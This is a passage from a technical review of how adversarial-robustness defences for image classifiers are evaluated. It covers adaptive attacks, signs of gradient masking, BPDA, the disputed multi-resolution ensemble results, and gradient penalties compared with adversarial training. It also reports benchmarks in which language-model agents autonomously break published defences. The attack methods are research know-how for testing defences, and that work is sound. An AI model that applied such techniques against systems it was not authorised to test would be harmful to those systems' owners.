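Newer attacks give a less direct indication. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that learns from its earlier successes. Before each run of PGD, it moves the image in a direction that changes a weighted sum of the logits. The weights are random in the first round, and later rounds favour the weight signs that led to adversarial examples on that model.

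To save time, the attack also ranks the surviving images by their margin loss after each round, drops those farthest from being misclassified, and runs more steps on the rest. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per round at first and eventually reaches 97%. Dropped images count as robust, so dropping them can't make a model look weaker than it is.

Liu and colleagues tested 47 defended models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adaptive Auto Attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every one, but only by about 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

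| Defence | PGD on the margin loss | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Controlling the network's level sets | 40.26% | 40.22% | 39.83% |
| A defence labelled "Regularization" | 52.77% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

The last defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 77.68%. The new attack lowered AutoAttack's result by 0.46 points, the largest change among the 47 models, but AutoAttack had already shown that the defence didn't work. None of the changes would alter a comparison between defences that differ by a point or more.

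Adaptive Auto Attack is therefore a good way to save computation, for example when scoring many checkpoints. However, it relies entirely on gradients and has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack to use when gradients are useless. For the final comparison, it is safer to run both Adaptive Auto Attack and AutoAttack, and count an image as robust only if it survives both. Adaptive Auto Attack's small average gain comes from a set of models that AutoAttack handles well, and doesn't show how much an attack designed for a particular defence could still find.

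## Designing an attack for the specific defence

AutoAttack runs with the same settings on every network, so it can't adapt to anything unusual in the defence it is testing. Carlini and colleagues explain in their guidelines that such a test is only a minimum, because researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defences, and those attacks may well work poorly on a new one. An evaluator designs an adaptive attack by asking what could defeat the particular network being tested.

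Adaptive attacks can be weak too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They report that almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, though their case studies name three that had no explicit adaptive attack. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

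Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. Not every defence fell to zero robust accuracy; one detector-based classifier kept 37%, down from 55%. None of the attacks needed a new technique, which suggests that the original evaluators had the tools but didn't apply them thoroughly enough.

### Signs that an attack is failing

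In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The first five rows below are signs of gradient masking from this paper. The last three rows come from the case studies by Tramèr and colleagues.

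| Observation | Why it is suspicious | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | Extra steps should make the attack stronger | The longer attack is stuck at a minor peak in the loss |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows everything the other does, and more | The gradients are misleading |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing | The gradients are misleading, or the attack code has a bug |
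| Accuracy stays well above zero at very large ε | The attacker can erase the image entirely | The attack doesn't work, and results at smaller ε are suspect too |
| Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows | The larger region contains the smaller one and many more images | The attack isn't using the extra room |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | A converged attack has little left to find | The reported accuracy is still too high |
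| The margin loss does far better than cross-entropy | The two usually differ by a few points at most | The logits have an unusual scale, or the attack code is non-standard |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | Knowing the defence should help | The attack is badly adapted |

The large-ε test is the easiest to apply. One of the thirteen defences trains several networks whose outputs together form an error-correcting code. Its reported CIFAR-10 accuracy was 57% at ε = 0.031 and still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so it can't be right on more than 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. The reported 40% therefore shows that the attack was too weak. The defence's designers had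 concluded the opposite from their plot, because accuracy fell as ε grew.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which made gradients unstable by taking logarithms of outputs that had already passed through a squashing function. Removing those operations and attacking the margin reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

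Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs from 2018 as a sufficient test. The signs don't cover every case of gradient masking, which is a problem particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

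### Breaking k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all activation has jumps in its output that are meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. The paper that introduced it claimed that, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 with this activation reached 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues began by examining the original evaluation. Its gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Its black-box test used adversarial examples built on an independently trained copy of the network. Such examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy under attack. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network directly.

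Next they ran PGD for 400 steps, and the loss fluctuated wildly without steady progress. The attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. To see why, they plotted the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. The plot consisted of nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The attack has to cross many of these jumps, but the gradient describes only the flat stretch that the image is on.

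This suggested measuring the slope over a wider region. Suppose that changing one pixel value by u affects the loss as follows:

| Change u | Below −2 | −2 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

At u = 0 the gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't move. But the loss is higher at u = 5 (1.2) than at u = −5 (0.3), so an attacker who compares the two can tell that the pixel's value should go up. If the attacker draws u at random with a standard deviation of 8, about 80% of the draws are large enough to reveal this direction.

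For a whole image, the attacker adds and subtracts the same random noise δ, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and averages over many draws:

estimated gradient = average of [ (loss(x + δ) − loss(x − δ)) / (2σ²) · δ ]

Tramèr and colleagues ran their attack for 100 steps, using 20,000 perturbations with σ = 8/255 for each estimate. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Under AutoAttack, a network of this type had kept 18.5% accuracy.

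The formula printed by Tramèr and colleagues averages gradients at the perturbed points, but their text describes estimating the gradient from differences in the loss. The text is the better guide for repeating the attack. In the example above, the gradient is zero on every flat stretch, so averaging gradients would miss the jumps.

The attack needs about 2 million forward passes per image, roughly 300 times AutoAttack's average on the WideResNet in the previous section. A few hundred images are enough to expose a failure this large.

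The 0.16% result also shows that an added defence can destroy the benefit of adversarial training, since a ResNet-18 trained with PGD alone keeps over 40% accuracy. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. A comparison that tests a new defence combined with adversarial training may therefore need to use the adaptive attack during training as well as in the final test.

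### From one case to a procedure

The same approach works for other defences, in six steps.

1. Find the part that could mislead the attack. Likely suspects are rounding, compression, random noise, voting between networks, repeated logarithms and unusual training losses. The code is a better guide than the paper's theory. One classifier among the thirteen combined four terms into each class score, but only one of them varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone, with extra random samples to steady it, cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

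2. Choose a loss tied to the decision. The network trained with a replacement for softmax cross-entropy picks the class whose fixed centre is nearest to the image's internal features. Its highest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which is hard for cross-entropy to handle. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Moving the features directly towards each wrong centre in turn lowered it to under 0.5%.

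3. Replace or smooth the misleading part. An attacker can often leave out a voting rule or an unstable function while searching, or estimate the slope over a wider region as with k-winners-take-all. For a part with no useful gradient, the standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the part in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function in the backward pass.

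4. Average over randomness at every step. The average should cover all the random parts of the defence, and the loss being averaged must itself suit the defence.

5. Start from transferred examples. Attack a nearly identical network that has no misleading part, then continue from the resulting images on the full defence. A network that merely shares the architecture is usually too different.

6. Check convergence. Increase the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, vary the step size, and then try an attack that works on a different principle.

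The loss in step 2 should rise only when the attack gets closer to success. One of the thirteen papers used the highest score among the wrong classes as its loss. Suppose an image of a cat scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. If the attack adds 2 to all three scores, this loss rises from 1 to 3 while the prediction stays "cat". The dog score minus the cat score would have stayed at −2, correctly showing no progress.

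BPDA can be used, for example, against a defence that rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the derivative of the rounding is zero and the attack gets no signal. Since the rounded image is close to the original, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing derivatives. If the network's gradient at 96 is 0.02, the attack uses 0.02 for the original value of 100 and raises it. Athalye and colleagues found that the substitution should apply only to the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

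For randomised defences, two of the thirteen cases show how much the measured accuracy depends on the details of the attack. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers' adaptive attack averaged the results of several finished PGD runs, and accuracy stayed at roughly 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every PGD step and got 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% of the underlying network without the defence. The other defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone left 35% accuracy, and averaging 40 gradients per step reduced this to 15%.

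When a defence is randomised, the final score also has to account for luck. One randomised classifier misclassified 5 to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image would eventually succeed. A successful example should count only if it still causes an error when retested with fresh random draws.

Convergence alone can decide the result. An example is the ensemble whose training penalty encourages diverse predictions. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using ten attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues changed only the attack settings at first:

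| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| An attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so PGD had converged and still missed vulnerable images. Step 6 therefore ends with a different kind of attack.

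### The dispute over the multi-resolution ensemble

Multi-resolution ensembling, introduced in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), was an attractive rival to adversarial training. It needs no adversarial training and classifies an image in a single forward pass. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. When an attack started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class for 400 steps, the resulting image also had recognisable features of that class, as earlier researchers had seen with truly robust networks.

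Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence using its public code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then used a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues to check whether the original evaluation was strong enough. In this test, the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the original evaluation found 60%.

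Plots of the loss showed large spikes, mostly caused by the random noise and colour changes that the defence applies to each image. The rule for combining the layers' predictions also caused problems. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the class's highest score across layers is 0, and finally takes the third-highest score for each class. Most of the layers' scores therefore have no effect on the output for a given image, and the ones that do can change abruptly as the image changes.

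The attack followed much the same procedure as above. It replaced the combining rule with a plain average, attacked that easier network, and transferred the results. It then averaged over the randomness, continued from the transferred images on the full defence, and repeated this last stage several times. The table shows the accuracy after each addition in the first version of the paper, followed by the final result of the corrected version:

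| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Version 1: PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Version 1: with transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Version 1: with averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Version 1: with further steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Version 1: with restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Version 2: final result | 10.9% | 13.6% |

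The first version needed correcting because its attack exceeded the ε limit. Fort noticed the problem while trying to reproduce the results, and the attackers acknowledged it in December 2024. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traces it to how the code repeated the attack. Each round of PGD kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but from the second round on, that image was the previous round's output.

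A pixel value of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. Fort measured maximum changes of about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after two, three and four rounds. With the default of 20 rounds, the limit would have grown to 160/255. One published example had a plainly visible change of 83/255.

Most of the error is probably in the last row of version 1, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. The row before it may also be affected, since the same mistake is easy to make when continuing from a transferred image. On CIFAR-100, the corrected final result is one point higher than the figure in that earlier row, but with 100 images this difference could easily be chance.

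The correction changes the defence's measured robustness, but the original claim still doesn't hold. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble looks about 18 points more robust under AutoAttack than the PGD-trained network that Croce and Hein measured at 44%, but it is about 33 points less robust under the corrected adaptive attack. The networks differ and the sampling error on 100 images is about 3 points, but neither can explain a reversal that large. On CIFAR-100, the defence appeared to have no robustness in the first version, but it keeps about a fifth of its clean accuracy in the corrected one.

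Fort argues that the defence is stronger than this. A larger version of the ensemble, which uses all 54 layers of its network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a properly bounded attack. Fort, who helped design the defence, calls the figure preliminary. It was measured on a stronger model than the one in dispute, so it doesn't contradict the 13.6%, and it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

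Fort's other argument is that some successful attacks changed what people saw in the image. At a lecture, the audience mostly agreed with the network's classification of an altered house as a road and an altered sea as a mountain. Both images were chosen for the demonstration, and the audience picked from a short list of classes, so this is weak evidence about how often attacks change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that 10% of the successful adversarial images for their own model no longer fitted their labels. Even if the same were true for the ensemble, excluding those images would raise its CIFAR-100 accuracy by less than two percentage points.

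Two of the attackers, Carlini and Tramèr, had written much of the field's advice on evaluating defences, so experience doesn't prevent such errors. A check outside the attack code can catch these errors by testing whether each final image is within ε of the original test image. Tests for weak attacks won't catch them, because an attack that exceeds ε finds planted adversarial examples more easily.

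Non-standard attack code can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In one of the thirteen evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. On confident predictions the gradient was often 10^−5 or smaller, so each step barely changed the input. At ε = 0.1 the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. The defence's designers said they left out the sign deliberately, but a reader would have assumed they used the standard attack.

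### Should the baseline get an adaptive attack too?

An adaptive attack can lower a defence's measured accuracy, so using one only on the new defence favours the adversarially trained baseline. The baseline should face one too, although its accuracy will probably change little. Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD training doesn't obscure gradients, and the attack by Liu and colleagues, which adapts to each model, typically gave accuracies about a tenth of a percentage point below AutoAttack's.

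Because plain PGD training has no rounding, noise or voting rule to remove, an adaptive attack on it mostly means targeting each wrong class with the margin loss, adding steps and restarts, and trying the adversarial examples that fooled the other defence. Modified forms of adversarial training need closer attention, because some of them lost far more of their claimed accuracy under AutoAttack than plain PGD training did.

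Running the new attack on the baseline also tests the attack itself. If the code that exceeded ε had been run on a well-studied PGD-trained network, it would probably have reduced accuracy far below what years of published attacks had achieved, which would have been an obvious reason to look for a bug.

To put equal effort into attacking both defences, it makes more sense to apply the same stopping rule than to spend the same number of hours, because a defence with five unusual parts takes longer to investigate than one with none. It also makes sense to report the time, computation and ideas that went into each attack, including the ideas that failed. Carlini and colleagues advise people who build a defence to switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to break it, but it is safer to give the job to someone with no stake in either defence.

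### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they examined. Language-model agents that write and run code can vary their strategy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can break published defences on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as simple exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences in research code.

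An earlier preprint, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. It divides the work into four stages and counts how many of 51 real implementations an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through:

| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it usefully differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 |

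Twenty implementations failed at the first stage, before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations that used an outdated version of TensorFlow. The agents never found the right fix for defences with misleading gradients, and finding that fix is the hardest part of designing an adaptive attack.

These systems date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so running the same automated attack on both defences in a comparison would add little expense. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, though, because the benchmark counts a defence as broken only if accuracy falls below half its clean value. For a network with 85% clean accuracy, an attack that lowers robust accuracy from 60% to 45% would count as a failure, even though a drop of that size could easily reverse a comparison.

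### When to stop

No attack-based evaluation can prove that a better attack doesn't exist, so the evaluator needs a rule for stopping. Tramèr and colleagues explain why they stopped attacking the detector-based classifier at 37% accuracy. The defence was simple, and they had no reason to suspect gradient masking. The attack was also simple, which made bugs less likely. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also took the fact that attacks produced recognisable images as evidence for the defence. That last reason now looks weaker, because attacks on the multi-resolution ensemble also produced recognisable images, yet the ensemble had little robustness.

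For a comparison, a reasonable rule is to stop attacking a defence when all of these hold:

- Doubling the steps, and separately doubling the restarts, lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of the gap between the defences.
- An attack of a different kind finds almost nothing that the main attack missed.
- The attack finds nearly all the planted examples in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues.
- None of the warning signs in the table is present.
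- The evaluator has removed, replaced or separately attacked every part of the defence that could mislead the attack.

The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but tying it to the gap between the defences is useful. An attack that might still gain one point can't change the ranking if the defences are 20 points apart, but it can if they are 2 points apart.

Attack effort should go first to the defence that is ahead, because the ranking can change only if that defence's accuracy falls further. Suppose a model trained with a gradient penalty has 54% accuracy under AutoAttack and a PGD-trained model has 50%. If an adaptive attack lowers the gradient-penalty model's accuracy to 47%, the PGD-trained model is now ahead, and attacks on it must meet the same stopping rule before anyone declares it the winner. If the gradient-penalty model's accuracy falls to 12%, further attacks on it are unnecessary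 unless someone wants to know how robust it is in its own right.

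## What the head-to-head comparisons show

Finlay and Oberman (2019) and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) directly compared adversarial training with input-gradient regularisation. Both studies trained some networks with PGD and others with a penalty on the input gradient, then attacked them all. The 2019 study predates AutoAttack.

### The gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 in 2019

Finlay and Oberman used ResNeXt-34 with ReLU activations. Their adversarial training used seven attack steps per batch, with an ε of 2/255 or 8/255. Their regulariser penalised the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the right choice against an ℓ∞ attacker. They measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 test images. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

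| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |

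Finlay and Oberman conclude that adversarial training is about 5% more robust than their best models at both values of ε, but only one of the four possible comparisons fits that figure. When tested at 8/255, the model with the stronger penalty is 4.8 points behind the network adversarially trained at 2/255 and 12.7 points behind the one trained at 8/255. When tested at 2/255, it is 1.7 points behind the network trained at 2/255 and 4.4 points ahead of the one trained at 8/255.

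Someone who expects attacks at 8/255 would normally train at 8/255, so 12.7 points is the more relevant gap. The penalised network has 7.3 points more clean accuracy than the network trained at 8/255. However, the network trained at 2/255 is more accurate than either penalised network on unaltered images and at both attack strengths, so the penalty does not simply strike a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance (with 1,000 images, 1.7 points is about one standard error), but they all point the same way. The penalty's remaining advantage is that it took less than half the training time.

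Finlay and Oberman's attacks were good for their time. They ran PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two others, one of them gradient-free, and kept the smallest change that fooled the network for each image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack did better on a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of these networks.

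The estimated robustness bound is less trustworthy. At 8/255, it implies an error rate of at most 55.30% for the stronger penalty and at most 58.32% for adversarial training at 8/255, which favours the penalty. But the attacks caused errors on 58.69% of images for the penalised network, which exceeds the bound's maximum. The bound therefore can't show that the two defences are equally robust.

Finlay and Oberman report that their penalty protects better than adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. The mean change needed to fool a network was 0.81 with their strongest ℓ2 penalty, against 0.74 and 0.66 for the two adversarially trained networks. However, they had trained both of those networks against ℓ∞ attacks, so only the penalised networks were tested on the kind of attack they were built to resist. A fair test would have included PGD training with an ℓ2 limit. The network with the strongest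 ℓ2 penalty also had the lowest clean accuracy, 79.69%.

The ImageNet experiments included no adversarially trained network for comparison, because training one would have taken too long. The penalty raised the mean ℓ2 distance from 0.55 to 1.75, which shows that it helped but not how it compares with adversarial training.

### The gradient penalty on ImageNet in 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supplied the missing ImageNet comparison. They trained a Swin Transformer of the base size, Swin-B, from the same pre-trained weights with each defence, and tested the results with AutoAttack:

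| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

This is the best comparison of the two defences discussed here. Clean accuracy is almost equal, so the difference in robustness is easy to interpret. The baseline is also strong, with results close to those of a public Swin-B network trained with the same adversarial recipe, which has 76.86% clean accuracy and 56.16% under AutoAttack. Training with the penalty used most of that recipe, but with half the learning rate, a higher warm-up rate and a slightly larger batch. These changes are reasonable given how sensitive the penalty is to the optimiser.

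At 4/255, the standard limit for ImageNet, adversarial training leads by 4.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, but Waseda and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for their defence on CIFAR-10. Unless the variation here is several times larger, chance can't explain the gap. The penalty used about 60% as much compute as adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show which defence is better at equal compute.

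The gap shrinks to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that it might be larger if adversarial training had also used a smaller ε. Finlay and Oberman's results support this, since their network trained at 2/255 was six points more accurate at 2/255 than the one trained at 8/255. But the penalty's strength also depends on ε and was also set for 4/255, so both defences would need retraining before they could be ranked at the smaller limits. At larger limits, up to 32/255, the gap grows but stays below ten points, though these figures come from 100-step PGD alone.

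Making the penalty stronger doesn't close the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues continued training with a range of penalty weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 52.48% with a weight of 1.4, still 3.6 points behind adversarial training. At that weight, clean accuracy had fallen by about 1.5 points, to below the adversarially trained network's. Interpolating between the two penalised networks suggests a gap of about 4.2 points at equal clean accuracy.

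Measurements of the loss around each image suggest why the gap persists. At the unaltered image, the input gradient has a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.31 in both networks, and the curvature is about the same. Along the direction of an attack, however, the slope and curvature rise faster in the penalised network, and the loss's average departure from linearity within ε is more than twice as large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the unaltered images, the only points where training penalises the slope of the loss.

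Applying the penalty at randomly perturbed images instead helped little. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.66% to 52.04% after ten further epochs with random noise added to the images. Random points near an image are apparently a poor substitute for the points an attack would find.

### Other networks and CIFAR-10 again

The size of the gap depends on the network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with ReLU and two smooth activations, for 50 epochs each. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255.

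| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With either smooth activation, the penalised network has less than three points lower robust accuracy than the baseline and about one point higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller than on Swin-B, but the baseline is weaker. A public ResNet-50 that other researchers trained adversarially, with ReLU, has 63.99% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, both higher than any network in the table. It leads the best penalised network by 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 points of robust accuracy. The shortened recipe was adequate for isolating the effect of the activation function, but this lead makes it a poor guide to how the two defences would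 compare after full training.

A weak baseline matters even more in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 300 epochs with each defence and tested it at 8/255. The penalty reached 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while PGD-3 reached 69.81% and 42.05%. The penalty's gain of about eight points in clean accuracy looks like a good exchange for the loss of about 2.5 points in robustness.

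But PGD training does much better in the FastAT Benchmark. The ResNet-18 networks that Pan and Yao trained with PGD beat the penalised one on both measures, with or without weight averaging. With averaging, the lead in robust accuracy is almost 11 points.

The experiment shows that a gradient penalty can produce some robustness on CIFAR-10, but the 11-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much worse it is than adversarial training. The undefended network in the same experiment reached only 89.38% clean accuracy, compared with 95.64% for Finlay and Oberman's, so the training recipe may not have suited the dataset, and a better one might improve the penalty's results too. The published table also lists the adversarially trained baseline as trained at ε = 4, although the test was at ε = 8. That label may have been copied from the ImageNet experiments by mistake, since training at a smaller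 ε usually gives higher clean accuracy and this baseline's is unusually low.

### How thoroughly the penalised network was attacked

Small gradients are a classic source of false robustness, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a series of checks on their penalised Swin-B, which had 51.58% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice as many steps in AutoAttack, except in Square Attack | 0.02 points more successes |
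| An extended AutoAttack with further losses | 0.08 points more successes |
| 100-step PGD | 54% accuracy |
| 100-step PGD along the ℓ2 direction, within the same ℓ∞ limit | 65% accuracy |
| Images built on the adversarially trained network | 63.59% accuracy |
| Increasing ε | accuracy falls smoothly to 0% |

None of these results is a warning sign. The attacks have converged, the white-box attack succeeds more often than the transferred images, and PGD overestimates accuracy by only about 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for ten-step PGD on the public adversarially trained Swin-B. The Jacobian penalty, by contrast, lost almost all its claimed robustness under AutoAttack.

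However, none of the attacks on the list was written for this defence. In their discussion of adaptive attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack is enough because it includes targeted, boundary and gradient-free attacks. An evaluator could go further by starting an attack from many points near the edge of the permitted region, because the penalised network is flat at the image and steeper farther away. The attack could also start from the images that fooled the adversarially trained network and optimise them further against the penalised one. The published check only transferred them. It would also be worth running Square Attack for longer, because the convergence check left its budget unchanged.

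Such attacks can't reverse the ranking at 4/255, because the penalised network is already behind and they could only widen the gap. They could, however, overturn the claim that the penalty achieves over 90% of the robustness of adversarial training. That claim holds as long as the penalised network's true accuracy is above about 50.5%, only a point below the measured figure. The penalty's advantage in computation would also be worth less if the gap were ten points instead of five.

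### GradAlign and other penalties added to adversarial training

Of the alternatives to the gradient penalty, single-step adversarial training is the closest to it in training compute. On Swin-B, just before single-step training collapsed, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.8 points below the gradient penalty's. A method that prevented the collapse with little extra compute would therefore be a direct competitor to the gradient penalty, and several of the penalties in the FastAT Benchmark are designed to do this.

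GradAlign prevents the collapse. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain single-step training and 47.99% with GradAlign. But N-FGSM gets similar results without a regularisation penalty. It starts from random noise that can exceed ε and adjusts the size of the attack step to match.

| Dataset | GradAlign: AutoAttack | GradAlign: seconds | N-FGSM: AutoAttack | N-FGSM: seconds |
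|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.99% | 5,612 | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.37% | 5,613 | 24.86% | 2,063 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.87% | 35,944 | 18.79% | 8,163 |

The CIFAR-10 difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of either method. The CIFAR-100 difference is suggestive at most, with only three runs each. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM is ahead by 0.9 points, many times what chance would produce given the small spread between runs. GradAlign takes about three times as long as N-FGSM on the CIFAR datasets and over four times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. These results don't justify the extra time, though results at a larger ε, where collapse is more likely, might.

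Another penalty, AAER, targets "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The benchmark tests AAER in combination with N-FGSM, so N-FGSM alone is the right baseline. In this shared recipe, adding the penalty didn't improve accuracy under AutoAttack, which fell from 47.77% to 47.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.86% to 22.74% on CIFAR-100.

ELLE and NuAT are less predictable. Apart from the CIFAR-10 run that collapsed, ELLE was about as robust as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, and the two were practically tied on Tiny-ImageNet, at 18.81% and 18.79%. ELLE was stable across all three Tiny-ImageNet runs but took more than twice as long. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.7 points behind. ELLE was least stable on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three datasets, although Pan and Yao observe that training tends to become less stable as the dataset gets harder.

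NuAT seems to fail in two different ways. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 25.37% under ten-step PGD, 21.63% under 50 steps and 14.41% under AutoAttack. These drops suggest gradient masking, since the extra 40 steps changed N-FGSM's accuracy by only 0.2 points. NuAT's clean accuracy also varied widely between runs, and the best and worst must have been about 25 points apart or more. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was about the same as for other methods, but its clean accuracy was just 26.63%, compared with 47.50% for N-FGSM, so the network apparently failed to learn the task. Fixing the masking would require a better attack during training, while fixing the failure to learn would require a weaker penalty or a different learning rate.

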